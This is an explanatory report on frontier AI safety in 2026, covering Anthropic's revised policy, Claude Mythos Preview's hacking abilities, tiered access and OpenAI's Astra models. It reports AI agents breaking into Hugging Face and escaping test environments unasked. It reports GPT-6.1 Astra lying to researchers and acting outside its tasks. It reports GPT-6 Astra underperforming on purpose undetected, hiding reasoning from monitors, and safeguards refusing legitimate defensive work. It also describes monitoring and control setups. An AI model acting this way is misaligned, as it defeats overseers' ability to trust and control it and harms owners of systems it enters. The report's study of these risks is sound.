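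Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, but in that case the promise had given people less protection than they thought for more than two years.

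Their overall view began as "rather negative" and became more favourable. They welcome the new Risk Reports, which require Anthropic to assess the danger from its models every three to six months and explain why it is going ahead, including with some models it uses only internally. They also welcome the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. They are less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

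Williams and Freund also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may copy the weaker promise without adding the reports. Another concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public versions of its reports. They think it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level, neither of which would depend on what a competitor did. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. A later section covers what Anthropic and its rivals have since asked governments to do.

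Anthropic has met at least some of its new goals. One was to build a system that finds jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with several months of outside attempts. This suggests that a public goal can still motivate a company that has not threatened to pause if it misses the goal, though Anthropic both wrote this goal and judged whether it had been met.

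### What outsiders can check

To apply Appendix A, Anthropic needs to know what its rivals are building in private and how well they protect it. It concedes that in many cases "we will not have enough information" and that it will have to use its judgement. Outsiders have even less information. Anthropic also has an interest in what it concludes, since it can avoid a delay by deciding that a careless rival is close behind.

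Even the threshold inside the company is difficult to judge. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing normally make training 9 times as effective each year, so doubling the rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This fits its aim of detecting a runaway acceleration, but AI could be doing a large share of the research without triggering the threshold.

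Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR, which had also reviewed OpenAI's open-weight tests, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In Anthropic's example, that would be about 76 times a year instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner says most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

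Anthropic gave METR this access before it had declared any model highly capable, the point at which its policy can require an outside review. This partly answers the complaint that the company relies on self-reporting. But METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could speed up other developers. That may well be true, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be useful to a rival. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, which is still much better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

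On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and that he found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic now has to follow the commitments in Appendix A, which depends on how soon it expects a highly capable model and what it believes about its rivals. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

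The announcement gives some support to the defenders' point about incentives. Anthropic declared, based on expectations alone, that it had crossed a serious threshold, at a time when doing so no longer required it to pause. However, companies that sell shares can be sued for hiding important risks, so the law may have encouraged Anthropic's candour more than the new policy did.

In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their rivals. Most of the companies did not quantify how much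 risk they would accept or specify the abilities at which they would pause development. The scores, which predate Anthropic's rewrite, measure written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy.

Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 was more cautious than its written promises. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Appendix A probably did not require this, because OpenAI was so close that Anthropic would have struggled to show it had a clear lead. The pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training, but it counts against the prediction that, without a binding promise, Anthropic would never stop while its competitors carried on. Because the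 pause was voluntary, Anthropic's rivals, and the governments trying to plan around it, have less reason to expect another.

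## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld because of what it could do in cyberattacks

Anthropic had already held back a model in 2026 before the pause in November. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic had test results to support its decision, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over mostly hypothetical harms.

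### What Anthropic's tests found

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something it should not, such as crash or reveal a password. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They gave each copy of the model a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not report the same mistake. A final copy then checked each report and discarded the trivial ones.

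The differences from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, were large:

- Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times.
- Anthropic ran both models on about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and graded the results on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of what the program does next, ten times.
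- Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Some of the flaws were subtle. FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, numbers the pieces of each video frame and reserves 65,535 to mean "no piece". A frame built with 65,536 pieces would give a real piece the reserved number, and FFmpeg would then write data outside the memory meant for it. Automated tools had run that line of code five million times without catching the mistake. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw, now fixed, would be hard to exploit.

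Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This suggests that the model can considerably help people without security training carry out attacks, though Anthropic described no comparison group, and its engineers know far more about software than most people.

Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyberattacks. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Any rival that improves its model's coding will therefore probably make it better at hacking too, even if unintentionally.

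### Project Glasswing

Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that could use it to repair their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

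Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for the model. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security, because volunteers maintain much of the software that companies and governments depend on.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and thought some of them might not safeguard those models. It wanted to eventually release models of this class to everyone, but only with safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers. It planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model.

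### What outsiders made of the claims

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports the claim of a large advance. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the test that Kimi K3 later took. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

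A newer version of the model did better a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, in three of ten. No model had finished the second simulation before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most useful independent review, separates exploiting flaws from finding them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

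Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The number of serious published vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model searched better than earlier tools.

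Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. The curl result gives him some support, but his objection leaves out the ability that worried Anthropic most, which was combining several weaknesses into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company restricted the model largely because of this ability. The outside evidence of a jump is also strongest for this ability.

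Others suspected that Anthropic held the model back because it cost too much to run. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a Reddit user who argued this, and reports that others compared the announcement with GPT-2. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for the latest Mythos model, about a third of what it planned to charge for the first. A shortage of computing power could have been an additional reason in April, but it cannot explain why Anthropic has since sold the same underlying model to the public with its hacking abilities blocked. The publicity was certainly valuable, and the credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million because it sets the price at which participants spend them.

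### The argument for a head start

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders in the end. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed random data into a program until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard part of making software safe. A company can also search its own code before it ships a product, when attackers don't yet have access to it. The transition is dangerous because software in use still contains decades of old mistakes, and attackers suddenly have an easy way to find them. If defenders get the model first, they can remove some of those mistakes before attackers start looking.

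This works only if defenders fix flaws before rivals catch up. Once a fix is written, every user still has to install it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn recently published flaws into exploits. A stronger model therefore gives users less time to update.

Restricting access also requires keeping unauthorised users out, and this failed on the first day. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that a small group on the chat service Discord had used Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April. One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group still had access two weeks later. The group had reportedly not attacked anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

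These people were enthusiasts who collect information about unreleased models, and they demonstrated their access to a journalist. If they could get in within a day, a foreign intelligence service plausibly could too, and it would have kept its access secret. Access is hard to guard when more than 50 organisations and their contractors have it, and it gets harder each time Anthropic adds another organisation to improve defence.

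### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic reportedly expected other developers to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 18 months, according to Yaabot. Some of them moved faster:

- **April.** OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as the early version of Mythos Preview, though clearly weaker than the version Glasswing's partners had.
- **July.** Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which anyone can now download, got slightly further than Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated network attack but not as far as Mythos Preview.
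- **September.** OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, and that it would reserve the strongest of those abilities for trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

Defenders thus had at most about five months before another leading company could do what Mythos Preview did. If open-weight models kept to the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found in July, they would catch up between August and November 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI models' hacking ability doubled every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace.

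Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, where Anthropic publishes figures:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to the projects | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Only a small part of the thousands found | Under 1% of those found |
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| About the start of September | About 2,500 | 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

The May figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard. Even on the higher count, projects fixed only about 22 flaws a week over the summer. At that pace, fixing the roughly 1,900 valid reports still open would take 20 months. Anthropic also had more than 23,000 other findings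 that it had not yet reported, because people have to check each one first.

A shortage of people causes most of the delay. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and that some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Paid staff repairing their employer's code moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks.

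The backlog may also be less dangerous than its size suggests. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical in severity, but the maintainers agreed with that label for only 51.3%. Contractors hired by Anthropic had matched Claude's ratings much more closely. Maintainers know better how people use their software, though they also have some reason to play down its faults.

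The largest figure Anthropic gives is 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, found by Glasswing's partners between April and July. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* notes that this figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many they had fixed. Todd also reports there that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, about the usual rate for published flaws. That is good news about the flaws defenders found first, but it is limited evidence of what attackers would do with such a model of their own.

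On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for the cyber threat, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Glasswing probably made browsers, operating systems and cloud services, which billions of people use, safer than they would otherwise have been. But the head start was far too short for volunteer-run software.

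### Fable: the same model with its hacking blocked

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Weeks later, on 9 June, it released one, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* shows that the industry was already discussing a companion model, Fable 5, that month.

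Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the latest Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. On a set of scientific tasks, Anthropic scored Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%, so the safeguards make very little difference to most scientists.

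Safeguards interfere more with legitimate work in computer security than in biology. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models "block most cyber work", and that it is still trying to reduce mistaken refusals of people who want to write secure code. The biology classifiers can let ordinary biology through because few biologists need to make a weapon, but security defenders often have to write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real.

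Anthropic had said that nobody had solved this problem, so it is fair to question whether the company solved it in a few weeks. The best outside evidence that it made progress is FAR.AI's July tests, which found no universal jailbreak against Fable 5, though a state-backed group could mount more sophisticated attacks than the testers tried.

### The three tiers of October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security professionals. Customers now apply for one of three levels of access, and Todd describes who can have each. Anthropic also tested how the levels behave on simulated attacks with several stages:

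| Level | Who can apply | What they can do | Simulated attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Anyone | Little security work | All |
| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Respond to break-ins, take malware apart, confirm flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also test systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission | None of 50 |
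| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test power grids, flight systems, telephone networks or transfers between banks | Work with the fewest blocks | Not reported |

Red Team customers are still barred from using the model for the most destructive acts, such as deploying ransomware. In the test, though, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks at this level, the same number as with no safeguards. Once a customer has this access, protection depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic chose the right customer and notices if something goes wrong. The French-speaking activist who ran a month of attacks on stolen Claude keys would have found a Red Team customer's key much more useful. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although it is working on a way to monitor them without storing their conversations itself.

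### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI divides access in much the same way. It sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but holds back the model's strongest hacking abilities. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security work, to a few approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release because the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands.

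Customers must belong to Daybreak Red, the highest level of OpenAI's security programme, and then get further approval for this model. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also requires them to make every employee prove their identity in at least two ways when logging in, a sensible precaution against stolen accounts. OpenAI plans to offer the model to all Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says in its own *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This addresses misalignment as well as misuse, since a security tool that enters someone else's network without permission does harm even when its user is honest.

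The results suggest another large improvement in models' ability to exploit software flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that FAR.AI had tested in July, exploited 166 with the same tools. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit real flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for OpenAI's previous security model.

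Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, a test of staged attacks. It notes that each company's models faced different tasks, so the scores don't show that Mythos is better at cyberattacks.

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, half a year after Mozilla had been one of the fastest to act on Mythos Preview's findings. Some of the flaws may be in code that Mozilla had written since. Even so, a project that fixes everything one model finds cannot assume that it is safe from the next.

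### Who is left out

The company's choice of who got Mythos Preview left America's own cybersecurity agency, CISA, among those still waiting for access in April. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had got hold of the model before CISA. The agency advises hospitals, water companies and local governments, most of which had no hope of joining Glasswing themselves.

Choosing large software companies first was still reasonable. One fix from Microsoft or Apple protects everyone who installs it, including small clinics with no connection to Glasswing. But such fixes do not help with software that a water company commissioned for itself, or with old devices that nobody can update. A commenter quoted by InfoQ put the number of such devices in the hundreds of millions.

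Choosing who gets access also affects competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, had Mythos Preview from the start, while smaller firms selling the same services did not. Anthropic soon invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and the October tiers accept regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers. It has since offered free scans to open-source projects, and engineers to help protect power and water systems. These are improvements, but all except the 150 invitations came in October, after the head start of about five months had ended.

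Individuals still cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. This is a loss, because independent researchers find many important flaws, but companies are much easier to vet than individuals.

The US government also has a say in who gets access. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic first restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic and the government now review each applicant for Specialized Access together. A European electricity company that wants to test its own grid with the strongest tools therefore depends on a decision by the US government. The government is better placed than Anthropic to recognise a foreign spy, but it may have reasons to want a flaw in another country's systems left unrepaired.

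### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret by using mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Replacing that mathematics is harder than fixing a program that relies on it. In July 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods, and published them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The methods were HAWK, a proposed way of signing digital documents, and a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use.

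The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought it "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, and AI could test the new methods before everyone depended on them.

The next findings did concern systems in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that American AI companies had made discoveries that posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

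Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to reveal. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

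Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for Mythos Preview. A company can fix a software flaw in two weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method across the internet takes years, and a published attack would be useful to criminals and spies all that time. Anthropic also followed the same rule in July and December, publishing the attacks that could not yet hurt anyone.

Keeping the research nonpublic has caused confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes increasingly dire speculation that common forms of encryption were already broken and that banks had only days or weeks. Anthropic had also just published separate papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods, so people heard that the new cryptography might be weaker than expected just as the government was urging them to adopt it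 faster. The companies say the two sets of findings are unrelated, and the NSA has not announced any plan to drop the affected standard it uses.

A bank that does not know which methods are weak also cannot decide which systems to replace first, and outsiders cannot check the claim that the threat is not immediate. In April Anthropic had published digital fingerprints of its unreleased software findings. The fingerprints did not reveal the findings, but they will let anyone confirm later what the company knew at the time. The joint statement included no fingerprints, although the two companies could still publish them without helping an attacker.

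The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming limited to two companies and a few officials. That knowledge may soon spread, because two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, and will replace it sooner in their most critical systems.

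## OpenAI's Astra models: release, delay and a shelved version

Four months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a similarly dangerous model, called Astra. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra, released it, shelved the next version and released the one after that. The risk of misuse explains only some of these decisions. OpenAI was also worried that its models might cause harm without being asked to.

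| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main danger behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training for two weeks | Misalignment |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back | Not a delay |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking abilities restricted | Misuse |
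| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Misalignment |
| By mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Not a delay |

### The pause in August

In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well, so the model learns to cheat if cheating earns a high score.

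Astra itself raised a second worry. On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was Critical, it began adding the safeguards that its framework requires for Critical models in development, much as Anthropic had acted before it was sure about Claude Opus 4.

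OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and monitored every use of it as an agent. Work that met these conditions could continue. In its posts about the pause, OpenAI does not name the people who ordered it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to slow down because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from release, but OpenAI also held up training. Constantin also asked whether OpenAI had acted in time, since its agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding weeks.

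OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments still had to wait.

OpenAI reported that for every $100 of computing it spent running the models it monitored, it spent roughly another $20 on monitoring. Anthropic's newest classifiers for dangerous requests add only about 1% to computing costs, but their task is easier. OpenAI's system searches long sequences of actions and the model's written reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat its safeguards.

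### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited group of organisations in its Daybreak security programme got access first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get access within days.

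OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives the evidence for the Critical rating. In some tests, OpenAI's security experts told Astra to break into widely used software. The experts could supervise it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. In 29 hours, Astra developed a working attack on a version of a web browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

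Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold concerns attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", so these results alone would not have established that Astra had crossed it. A company trying to get around its own rules could have used them to argue that Astra was still one level lower. To its credit, OpenAI chose the stricter reading.

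After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, as the framework requires. OpenAI published a summary of the internal report on the safeguards, without details an attacker could use.

The system card came out on the day of the launch, so outsiders could not examine the full published case beforehand. On 9 September OpenAI added to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This important qualification should have been there when customers were deciding whether to trust the model with their files.

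Altman told Fox Business (*OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*) that the new safety standard was "why it took us a while to get it out". OpenAI released Astra 28 days after concluding that it might be Critical, a short wait by the standards of most industries. Nobody has published what the delay cost in lost sales.

### Safeguards on the public models

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, OpenAI described its precautions for research, internal use and public release. For public release, it aims to prevent both misuse and misalignment "at scale" through alignment training, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. The September system card explains how these measures work for GPT-6 Astra.

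OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs detectors on its internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes, to prevent misuse. If a detector flags an answer as likely to be harmful, the system holds it back while a second check determines whether to block it. Another classifier identifies conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking and sends the risky ones to a more capable model for assessment. Suspicious accounts get a stricter version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. It reserves the most sensitive help for vetted users. One access level for security work is called Daybreak Blue.

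| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks asking for help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused jailbreaks asking for the most dangerous biological help | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Refused harmful biology requests, tested by SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless biology requests, tested by SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |
| Wrote code to confirm a software flaw, ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
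| Wrote code to confirm a software flaw, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |

The first two rows make the improvement look somewhat larger than it is, because OpenAI built those jailbreaks to beat its earlier models. Both rows also cover only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers that protect it in use. Four private companies that attacked the complete system found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers did find some new jailbreaks, and the company added defences against them.

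SecureBio found that the extra protection raised the share of biologists' harmless requests that went unanswered from 1% to 4.7%. In computer security, ordinary access and Daybreak Blue differ greatly, and a defender who wants to check whether a flaw is real will almost always need trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some legitimate defensive work.

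Detecting misalignment requires a different kind of monitor, because the user's request may be harmless. OpenAI's monitor compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request, and can pause the work if, for example, the agent starts deleting files. In ChatGPT, the user can often review what happened and let the agent continue. In some other products the task ends, and in certain cases the system can only send an alert. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, the agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes.

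The monitor also depends on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says has become less informative. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) made this its headline concern. OpenAI answers that GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall and evaded the monitors mainly when told to. Both points are true, but they mean that OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well as its best way of checking that behavior becomes weaker.

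The November account also describes faster controls on models in development. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that one has got online. Staff can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious event, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The 35-second halt replaces only the last step of that process, so a person or program still has to notice the problem quickly.

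### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

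All these faults are forms of misalignment, so better jailbreak defences or stricter account checks would not have fixed them. OpenAI's framework covers them indirectly, since it requires safeguards against a Critical model's own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which seems likely, the framework gave OpenAI little choice once the model had failed. But OpenAI justified its decision by its alignment standards and did not cite a threshold.

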